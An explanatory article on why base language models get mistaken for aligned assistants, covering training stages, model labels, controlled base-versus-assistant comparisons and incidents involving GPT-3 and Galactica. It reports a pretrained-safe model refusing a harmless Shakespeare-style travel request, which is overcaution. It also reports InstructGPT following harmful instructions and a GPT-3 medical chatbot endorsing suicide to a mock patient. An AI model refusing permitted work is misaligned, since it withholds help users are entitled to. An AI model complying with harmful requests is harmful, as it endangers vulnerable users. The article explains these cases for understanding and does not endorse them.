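# When the public mistakes a base model for an aligned assistant

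## What a base model is and how it comes to be taken for an assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Its developers feed it a very large body of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust it to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The chatbots most people know, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, began as base models, and their developers then trained them further to keep to the role of an assistant, answer requests and decline some of them. The public seldom meets a model without that further training, and when people do, they may judge its output as they would judge ChatGPT's and draw the wrong conclusion about what went wrong.

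This first stage, called pretraining, raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T. The sum doesn't measure whether the text is true or meets a reader's needs. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open French model of about 6.7 billion parameters, explains that the model should learn that "red" and "wine" often occur together, and put a lower probability on "blue" and "wine". The model learns facts the same way, because "Paris" is a likely word after a mention of the capital of France. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

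### The capital-cities example

The Lucie paper contains a short program for trying out the base model. It gives the model two lines of French. The first is a question about the capital of Spain, followed by the answer, Madrid. The second is the same question about France and ends at the question mark. The program sets the temperature to 1.0, so the software draws each token in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and it limits the output to 200 tokens.

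The model writes "Paris". Then it starts a new line, writes a question about the capital of Italy and answers it with "Rome". It goes on to write four more questions that nobody typed, with the answers London, Bern, Lisbon and Algiers.

The model produces both halves of this output by the same calculation. The prompt holds one line made of a question and a city, so a city is most likely to follow the second question, and Paris is the most likely city. After "Paris", the model again calculates what usually comes next in a document like this one. Two lines of questions about capitals look like the top of a quiz or school worksheet, which would have a third line. Each new line strengthens the pattern. The model did very well at the task it was trained for, since it kept the format and got every city right.

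In a chat window the same text looks broken. A user asks one question, and the model answers it, then goes on to write and answer questions about Portugal and Algeria. Pretraining did not teach the model to divide text into turns or to stop at the end of one.

Without the solved line about Spain, the result can be worse. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a subtler case, in which a base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, because good textbooks contain such passages. A grading program that reads only the first letter would record this as a reasoning error.

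The mismatch also occurs in reverse. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), researchers needed models to extend existing texts. Assistant models that were not explicitly told to continue the text tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it. So an assistant can look just as faulty in a completion interface, where the model is supposed to carry on what the user has written.

### From text predictor to assistant

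Instruction tuning comes first. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good response and train the model on them with the same next-token objective, but they usually score only the response tokens. The model therefore learns to write answers rather than users' questions. Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 was trained on about 1.38 million such examples, most of them generated by other language models. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise in which a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, initially rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and stops.

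In preference training, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices become a reward that the model learns to maximise. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the pairs to raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The small open model in *Instella* (2025) was trained on 2.3 million instruction pairs, then with DPO on 0.76 billion tokens to make its answers more helpful, accurate and safe. The Lucie instruct models had only the instruction training, so they are lightly tuned.

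Safety training often uses the same methods with different examples. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a model answered each harmful prompt several times, and a second model labeled the answers. When the answers to a prompt included both a refusal and an unsafe reply, the refusal became the preferred response and the unsafe reply the rejected one. The developers also mixed in ordinary instructions, because the safety data almost always paired short requests with refusals. Some developers begin safety training before any instruction tuning, and *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports safety gains from this approach.

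All these stages depend on a chat template, the hidden markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. The software wraps the user's message in markers and adds one that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes until it produces an end-of-turn marker. Lucie's developers added three such markers to the vocabulary at the instruction stage, so the base model was never trained on them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that even two chat models tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, can use different formats.

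The system prompt is the text at the top of the template, which the user normally does not see. It may include the date or instructions on how to reply. It does not change the model. An assistant has been trained to follow such instructions, but a base model processes a line like "You are a helpful assistant" as more text to continue.

Base models and assistants differ more than they used to, but the boundary between them has also become less clear. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, has grown from a relatively short stage into a massive one, according to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate phase whose data often include material already formatted as instructions. For example, a collection of instruction data called Flan v2 made up a fifth of the mix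 in the last phase of pretraining for the model Lucie.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without any template and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the paper calls a nearly pure base model, answered least often. Chan and colleagues accept that the border is fuzzy but point out that pretraining data, unlike instruction data, include wrong answers and bad arguments. That seems right, so "base" is a reliable guide to how developers trained a model but a weaker guide to how it will behave.

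### The labels

| Label | What it tells the user | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| base, pretrained, "pt" | No post-training | How much instruction-like text the pretraining data held |
| foundation | Broadly trained, meant for adaptation to many uses | Whether it has had any assistant training |
| instruct, "it" | At least some instruction tuning | Whether preference or safety training followed |
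| chat | Tuned for conversation in turns | Whether preference or safety training followed |
| no suffix | Nothing by itself | Everything; the developer's custom decides |

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that such labels do not form a strict taxonomy, and their meaning can change even within one family of models. For the September 2025 release of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, the OSAI Index, which tracks the openness of models, lists the base model as Apertus-70B-2509 and the assistant as Apertus-70B-Instruct-2509. In the July 2026 release, the assistant has the name without "Instruct", since the sample code on Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page sends that model chat messages with a system prompt. Readers can therefore no longer assume that an Apertus model without "Instruct" in its name is a base model.

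The label "Instruct" can also mislead people about whether a model is aligned. The company FriendliAI hosts a version of ALIA-40b-Instruct, a model from a Spanish public project. According to its description, this checkpoint was tuned on 712,000 conversations but "has not yet undergone an alignment process". A later ALIA release with the same label has had safety and value alignment.

"Foundation model" causes more trouble in a public announcement, because a lay reader has no reason to think it means "unfinished". *ALIA and foundational models* (2025), an article on the Spanish government's open-data portal datos.gob.es, introduces the term through the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It presents ALIA-40b as Europe's most advanced public multilingual foundation model and suggests that ALIA could power virtual assistants for taxes and identity cards. The article explains that developers adapt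 foundation models by fine-tuning, but it does not mention that ALIA-40b is a base model without instruction tuning or alignment, which the developers state at the top of the *ALIA-40b Model Card*. The Swiss web agency Liip also uses "foundation model" for Apertus 1.5, which is ready for chat, so the public cannot tell from the term alone whether a model is ready for chat.

### Four causes of a bad answer

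A sound model can give bad answers if the software around it uses the wrong template or settings. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, on five benchmarks. It averaged 38.2 per cent when given the bare questions and 0.0 per cent when the same questions were placed in a template from another developer's model. BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* recommends a temperature between 0 and 0.2 and advises against any repetition penalty (a setting that discourages the model from reusing words), because it makes the answers worse. The sample code for the ALIA base model sets a repetition penalty of 1.2, so a host (whoever runs a model and offers it to users) could make the assistant's answers worse by copying that line.

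Without assistant training, a model can fail a task it is able to do because it does not treat the prompt as a request. If a few worked examples fix the failure, the model had the ability. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked models to list four properties of a concept. With one worked example, more than half of the base models' outputs did not yield four properties, so the study moved to three examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also used worked examples, to separate a failure to follow the instruction from a lack of ability. With them, its base model came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five. Worked examples are an imperfect test, because a model may copy their surface features. In *The Grounding Gap*, examples chosen to favour one category moved the base models' answers towards it by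 6 to 8 percentage points.

A model without safety training may understand a request and comply when it should have declined. Instruction tuning without safety training can make this problem more visible, because it teaches the model to follow instructions. A fluent, relevant and harmful reply is therefore better evidence of missing safety training than of incompetence.

Some models perform badly because of limited capability or poor training data. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, Lucie-7B scored 8.4 per cent after its main pretraining phase and 23.5 per cent at the end of pretraining, and its developers suspect that the data contained too little mathematical text. Instruction tuning raised the score of Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 by nearly 20 points on the same problems, but a second version, tuned only on human-made data, did not show that gain. On English tests in general,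 both tuned versions fell clearly below the state of the art. Gouvert and colleagues conclude that this gap probably comes from pretraining, because it existed before tuning. Apertus may be another example. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, recalls that some users called it "unusable" within weeks of its launch. An instruct version was available from the start, so a lack of instruction tuning is a poor explanation for complaints from anyone who used that version.

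One bad answer can have several of these causes at once, and a screenshot rarely shows which.

### Blaming the wrong cause

Misattribution here means blaming a failure on the wrong cause. The public makes this mistake when it sees a base model ramble and concludes that its makers are incompetent or that the model knows nothing. Chan and colleagues describe the same error among researchers, who infer a limit of reasoning from a wrong answer without knowing whether the model was trying to answer. They call this the "instruction-following confound." Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives their point some support. He found that the truth of negated statements could be read almost perfectly from the internal states of every base model he tested, although several of them answered poorly until post-training.

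Developers can make the opposite error by too readily blaming a model's failures on missing training. "It is only a base model" or "it has not been aligned yet" may be true and still explain little. Gouvert and colleagues write that they never set out to build an all-purpose assistant like ChatGPT and lacked the means to collect the data for one. That explains clumsy conversation and is relevant to the public launch of Lucie in January 2025, but it does not explain the mathematics scores, which their own analysis traces to the pretraining data. Blaming missing training is credible when worked examples, the right template or a properly tuned version of the same model make the failure go away.

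For the public to mistake a base model for an assistant, the model generally has to look like a chat partner. This can happen without anyone intending it. The ALIA developers' sample prompts are mostly unfinished sentences such as "The future of AI is", while Microsoft Azure's *bsc-lt-alia-40b* page, for the same base model, offers the question "What is Deep Learning?". The model's own output may add to the impression. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the internal direction that marks the assistant character in tuned models and applied it to base models, which then began to write as helpful human types. This suggests that much of the character is already there after pretraining. A base model can therefore sound like an assistant for a sentence or two before its output drifts.

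The mistake also requires an audience that expects an assistant. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, Barolo (2026) argues that the prevailing picture of language models as conversational partners leads some people to trust them too readily, while a poor understanding of what the models are leads others to dismiss them. Barolo does not measure this effect, but the argument fits a public whose only experience of language models has been with finished assistants.

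Finally, users get no effective warning. The ALIA card has a warning in its first line, where a developer who downloads the model will see it, but someone who uses the model in another company's app has no reason to open the card.

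## Controlled comparisons of base and assistant versions

A screenshot of a bad answer is rarely enough to identify the cause, but an experiment can come close. Researchers can give the same requests to a base model and to an assistant tuned from it. The two models share the same pretraining, so a difference in their answers comes from the later training or from the prompt and settings. Researchers can then change the template, the settings or the worked examples one at a time.

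### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The best-known early comparison is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI published in March 2022, some months before it launched ChatGPT. The team started with GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write good responses to prompts, and tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. Labellers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings.

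The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. Its training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the response labellers preferred to y₂ and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. In the last step, reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts pushed the tuned model towards responses with high scores. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had instruction tuning and preference training but no training to refuse. For potentially harmful requests, the team prioritised helpfulness during training.

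The team used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, give or take 3 points. To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, the team also tried putting worked examples before each prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and the team kept the one with the highest reward score. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to this version of GPT-3 in 71 per cent of comparisons.

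Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 35 points more than that. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt cut this lead by 14 points, so that much of GPT-3's failure came from not treating the prompt as a request. The other 21 points came from training, although better examples might have closed more of the gap.

The labellers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, so weak capability is a poor explanation for their low opinion of GPT-3. Some of the printed examples show why they rated it poorly. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. Asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate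 the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about code roughly half the time. Two people who each tried that question once could therefore have formed opposite views of the model.

The prompts came mostly from people who were using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have biased the comparison in its favour. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

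Tuning also made the answers more truthful. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But it could still accept a false premise. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several reasons. An invented fact is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks assistant training.

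The toxicity results show that following instructions is different from being safe. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT also did no better on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it follows harmful instructions.

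### What tuning changes, token by token

GPT-3's partial recovery with worked examples suggests that a base model already holds much of what an assistant's answer needs. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much. They had an assistant answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked where the base model ranked the assistant's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

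For Meta's base model Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of token positions were unshifted. Across three pairs of base and tuned models of this size, only 5 to 7 per cent were shifted. The shifted tokens mostly concerned manner or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name, weight and length were at unshifted positions. The two models differed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

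These figures need careful interpretation because the method returns the base model to the assistant's text at every token. A base model running alone gets no such correction. If its first few tokens begin another question, everything afterwards builds on that question, so a small difference at the start leads to a completely different text. The result is good evidence that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, but it does not mean that someone who types a question into a base model will get 78 per cent of a good answer.

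Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models answer like assistants without any further training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three requests with example answers, which engage with the question, list the details and close with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to hurt a friend who stole money, and the answer consoles the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests a better response. To compare URIAL with other methods, the researchers had GPT-4 score answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT score the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. Human judgements matched the models' in 87.8 per cent of paired comparisons.

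| Version of Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base, simple template only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base, plain worked examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base, worked examples chosen to resemble each request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

The third row is the most useful for finding causes. Examples that resembled the request brought the base model close to the chat version in helpfulness but left its safety score near the bottom. Rambling and harmful compliance are therefore separate failures, and fixing the first does little to fix the second. URIAL raised both scores because it also covers how to handle harm. The written description may account for much of the safety gain, at least in a larger model. The base version of Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with the description and a single example about renewable energy, compared with 1.50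 with a simple template.

Some base models scored higher with URIAL than their official assistant versions did. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while its instruct version averaged 4.44. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the instruct version answered that it had not changed. Lin and colleagues suspect that tuning had caused the model to lose knowledge. If so, it would be wrong to blame the error on a lack of training, because training caused it. Lin and colleagues still recommend tuning for coding, mathematics and work as an agent.

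### Second turns and settings

Other researchers found the gap harder to close. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested more pairs of models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Only 8 per cent of Lin and colleagues' requests had come from MT-Bench. One of the new pairs included GPT-4-Base, the pretrained-only version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to for research.

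With the URIAL prompt, GPT-4-Base scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the assistant version of GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama-3-70B showed a similar drop, from 7.71 to 5.09, while its instruct version went from 8.96 to 8.51. A base model with a good prompt may thus pass for an assistant on the first question but do much worse on the follow-up.

Zhao and colleagues guessed that second-turn scores were low because URIAL's examples have only one turn each. With two-turn examples, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its instruct version. The longer examples closed part of the gap, and the remainder is the best measure here of what assistant training adds.

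In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also isolated the effect of settings. They ran the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 with no examples, at temperature 0 and with a mild repetition penalty. It scored 6.61 on the first turn, not far below the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature, whereas the instruct version did about equally well at every setting they tried. Tuning seems to make a model less sensitive to a host's poor choice of settings. A base model run at temperature 1, the value in Lucie's sample program, lacks this protection, and its users may blame the model for problems that a different setting would have prevented.

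Templates similarly affect whether a base model answers a question. Liu and colleagues used 500 mathematics questions to show that Qwen2.5 base models answer without any template. They also tried a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant. With it, the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often instead of continuing the text. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the earlier failures to answer came from the format.

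Worked examples are an imperfect test of ability, and they can also make a model do worse. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B six examples with each answer moved to the wrong question, its first-turn score was 2.13, compared with 7.81 with the correct pairs and 6.25 with no examples. Even correct examples can lower a model's score. On the five mathematics benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8 per cent with four worked examples and 38.2 per cent with the bare questions. A model that fails with worked examples may therefore still have the ability being tested.

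### Refusals from base models

Base models often refuse harmful requests even though they have had no safety training. For *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat version of each. They counted answers that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and the chat versions 90 per cent. According to the post's summary, both kinds of model refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the refusals were not random. LLaMA 1 7B on its own refused about half of the harmful requests. A later check on Pythia 12B, a base model with openly documented pretraining data, found a refusal rate of 13 per cent.

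Next-token prediction can account for these refusals. The template labels the reply as coming from an "Assistant", and in ordinary writing an assistant who receives a shocking request may well decline. Apologies like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are also very common online. ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data are another possible source for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. But Meta collected the data for LLaMA 1 before ChatGPT came out. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were what the post calls "incompetent refusal", in which the model responds that it does not understand or cannot help.

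Pythia, too, refused every harmful request when the researchers opened the prompt with a description of a helpful and polite assistant. In many cases its reply was that it was unable to do the task. A member of the public who saw such a reply would probably think the model was stupid.

The refusal rates are rough because counting stock phrases misses refusals worded differently, and small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the official chat template, so the researchers had to modify the template before they could measure anything. Each percentage therefore applies only to a specific combination of model and template. The comparison still shows that a refusal does not prove a model has had safety training.

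The label "Instruct" does not guarantee refusals either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The test differs from the LessWrong one, so the result does not show that this assistant is less safe than a base LLaMA. The rate suggests that safety training was absent or weak, but it is hard to say what was missing because Mistral has not disclosed how it aligned the model.

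Developers can also build safety into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares two models, before any instruction tuning, on prompts that invite an unsafe continuation. The standard base model produced one 44 per cent of the time, and the model with safety-oriented pretraining 11 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the rate for a base model fell from 9.89 to 2.92 per cent when pretraining included safety reflections, and to 1.01 per cent in a second variant. The starting points are too far apart to compare the two studies, but within each study, models without any instruction tuning differed greatly in safety.

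Building safety into pretraining can cause failures that users would notice. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, a model trained this way, declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

### Assistant text in the pretraining data

Readers of the LessWrong post asked whether Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were really base models. They pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. They also quoted the technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixed in instruction data. According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Qwen2.5's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs that instruction-tuned Qwen2 models had generated.

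That paper suggests that these question-and-answer pairs gave Qwen2.5's base models a built-in ability to follow instructions. The models could, for instance, put the letter of a multiple-choice answer in a box on request. Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that the paper's training method failed on them. The two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the pairs were responsible.

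The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment from a series of small Chinese and English models. The developers continued pretraining one partly trained model in two ways, for 50,000 steps each. One branch received natural text, with extra weight on books, papers and encyclopedias. The other received the same mixture plus 7 per cent instruction data, and nothing else differed.

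| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a text) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

Both branches are base models by the usual definition, because neither had any post-training. Yet one scores more than twice as high as the other in school mathematics. The developers remark that the effect is large enough to reorder public leaderboards. HellaSwag is the closest of the four tests to plain text continuation, so the lower score there may mean that the model had already lost some of its skill at predicting text, although one test is weak evidence. The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from learning to answer and how much from new mathematical content in the instruction data.

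Even a small share of instruction data can have a large effect. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which a mix with about 1 per cent instruction data, used between pretraining and post-training, significantly reduced the instruction tuning a model needed later. Some developers use much more. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian model, compared training on a mixture of web text and instructions with training on instructions alone, over 40 billion tokens. Training on instructions alone produced equal or better results on most tests of mathematics and reasoning.

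Pretraining is so large that even small shares of its data matter. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training. If 1 per cent of a pretraining set that size looked like conversations with an assistant, that share would be about 59 billion tokens, more than all of post-training.

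Some of this text gets into the pretraining data without any decision by the developers. Lin, the first author of the URIAL study, built a public demonstration called BaseChat, where anyone can talk to base models through the URIAL prompt. He noticed that the base version of Llama-3-8B often names OpenAI as its maker, although Meta built it, but he gives no rate. The most likely explanation is that the web text in its pretraining data includes conversations with ChatGPT, or at least many articles about it, so "OpenAI" is a probable word after a question about who made an AI assistant. A visitor who did not know this could easily accuse Meta of copying ChatGPT.

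So much assistant text is in circulation that its absence has become a selling point for base models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a model with about 400 billion parameters, states that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". Arcee released three versions from the same training run. Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. Base is the result of the full pretraining on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy that Arcee saved at 10 trillion tokens, before adding any instruction data. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists "Instruction data: None" and warns that the model is not aligned for safety, helpfulness or conversational tone.

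The card for the middle version, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, is less informative. It describes a model from before "any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning". The phrase refers to stages of training, but a reader could take it to mean that the model had never seen an instruction, and only the contrast with TrueBase suggests otherwise. Even TrueBase may have been trained on plenty of machine-written prose, because the dataset for the full run includes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

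### Missing tuning or weak capability

Given eight worked examples, TrueBase solved about 80 per cent of the problems in GSM8K. It is far larger than Lucie-7B, so the two are not directly comparable, but the result shows that a base model with no instruction data can be good at school mathematics. Lucie's score of 23.5 per cent at the end of pretraining therefore needs an explanation other than a lack of tuning.

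Gouvert and colleagues come close to a controlled test by tuning the same base model in two ways. Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 gained nearly 20 points on GSM8K, while the score of Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data hardly changed. Both versions had learned to answer requests, so both should have improved if Lucie's weakness had been a failure to treat the problems as questions.

The training data suggest a different cause. About 200,000 of the 1.38 million examples for v1.1, or one in seven, came from two collections of mathematics problems. The human-data version had about 215,000 examples and no collection devoted to mathematics. Gouvert and colleagues also tried several other mixtures with machine-written data, and v1.1 scored more than twice as high on GSM8K as the next best of them. The content of the tuning data therefore seems to have mattered more than tuning itself. But the two released versions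 also differ in how much data they used and who wrote it, so the comparison does not show that the mathematics problems alone caused the difference in scores.

Lucie's base model was also trained partly on instruction data. In the last phase of pretraining, which raised its GSM8K score from 6.7 to 23.5 per cent, half of the data was mathematical and another 30 per cent came from two instruction collections, Flan v2 and Aya. The Index experiment suggests that instruction data could have produced much of that rise. This earlier training may also explain why the human-data version did not improve, since its largest single source was again Flan, from which the base model had already learned how to answer such questions.

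On French tests, v1.1 kept the base model's relatively strong results, although only about 6 per cent of its tuning data was in French. The gap in English also remained after both kinds of tuning. Scores changed where tuning added new material and otherwise stayed roughly where they were after pretraining. None of these scores are for the instruct model that accompanied Lucie's original release, which its developers later replaced with v1.1 because v1.1 did better on benchmarks.

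## Public incidents with models that had only been pretrained

A public incident has none of the controls of an experiment. Someone types a request and posts the worst answer, and a reporter writes about it, usually without giving the settings and sometimes without naming the exact model.

These reports are good evidence of what a developer promised, what people typed, how the model responded and what the developer did next. They can't reliably show how often a model fails, because people rarely post unremarkable answers. They also leave out base models whose release drew no complaints, so a handful of incidents cannot show how risky such a release is.

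Public records of these incidents seldom establish the cause. Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, titled *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content*. The entry rests on a Twitter thread and two news articles, one of which cites the other for the withdrawal of the demo. An automatic classifier filed the case under false or misleading information and listed the cause as "AI". The entry has no information about how far Meta had trained the model, so a researcher relying on it could not know that the model that failed was a base model.

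### GPT-3 as a medical assistant

GPT-3 was still a base model in 2020, when the French health-technology company Nabla tested it for medical use. OpenAI's guidelines classed healthcare as a high-stakes use and listed diagnosis as unsupported. In *Doctor GPT-3*, a post on Nabla's website, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire repeat both warnings and then report the results of their tests.

The testers gave the model six tasks, ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis. One patient asked for an appointment with a 6 pm limit, and a few messages later the model suggested 7 pm. It found the charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits but could not add up the charges for several examinations. It missed a pulmonary embolism. In a test of mental-health support, it told the user that suicide was a good idea. In another conversation, it recommended recycling more to relieve stress.

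These errors probably have different causes. The model found the first charge in the insurance query, so it had treated the query as a question, and its failure to add the second charge looks like weak arithmetic rather than a lack of assistant training. Safety training is meant to prevent answers like the one about suicide, and GPT-3 had received none. The temperature setting also matters. At 0.9, the same input produced two contradictory answers, so one alarming reply does not show what the model would usually have written.

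Riera and colleagues blamed the way OpenAI had trained the model, meaning that it lacked medical and scientific expertise. They did not discuss whether further training as an assistant might have changed the answers. News coverage was blunter. The Register added in the headline of *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) that the chatbot had told a mock patient to kill themselves.

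The Next Web (2020) reported that Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), cited the test to support his view that scaling up language models would not produce intelligent machines. He had read a draft of Nabla's post, and two of his former colleagues had co-founded the company. But Nabla had tested one model at one stage of training, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. OpenAI had given its warning before the test, and Riera and colleagues ended by agreeing with it.

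### Galactica: what Meta released and what it promised

Two years later, LeCun himself defended a base model, Galactica. Meta released it on 15 November 2022 as five downloadable models, with between 125 million and 120 billion parameters, and opened a website where anyone could try it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of them from scientific papers. Meta trained the models on this set for a little more than four passes.

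All five sizes of Galactica, which was built by Meta's Papers with Code team, were base models. The team's instructions for programmers, *API for the GALACTICA model*, state that Galactica is "not instruction tuned" and needs the correct prompts to give good results. Meta's names for the sizes obscure this. Its model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, uses "base" only for the version with 1.3 billion parameters, which sits between "mini" and "standard", so a reader could easily conclude that the other four were something more than base models.

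Galactica's pretraining data did include some text that looked like instructions. Taylor and colleagues turned existing machine-learning datasets into written tasks with answers and mixed them in with the papers. These tasks came to 358 million tokens, or about 0.3 per cent of the total, compared with 7 per cent in the Index experiment. More than three quarters of the task tokens concerned the properties of chemicals. Question-answering sets supplied about 48 million and dialogue only 5 million.

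The team wanted the model to handle popular tasks such as question answering and summarising without fine-tuning, because many users lack the expertise for it. But Taylor and colleagues write that they do not advocate the method as an alternative to instruction tuning, which they thought would be useful follow-up work.

In Papers with Code's own examples, the 6.7-billion-parameter version gave a sensible explanation of a signalling pathway in cells when the prompt was a question followed by the word "Answer:". When the prompt asked for keywords describing a protein, the model listed five. It then started a references section, wrote a question about articles on a particular enzyme and answered it with a citation, none of which the prompt had requested. This is the same behaviour as Lucie's unrequested quiz about capital cities, but in the format of a scientific database.

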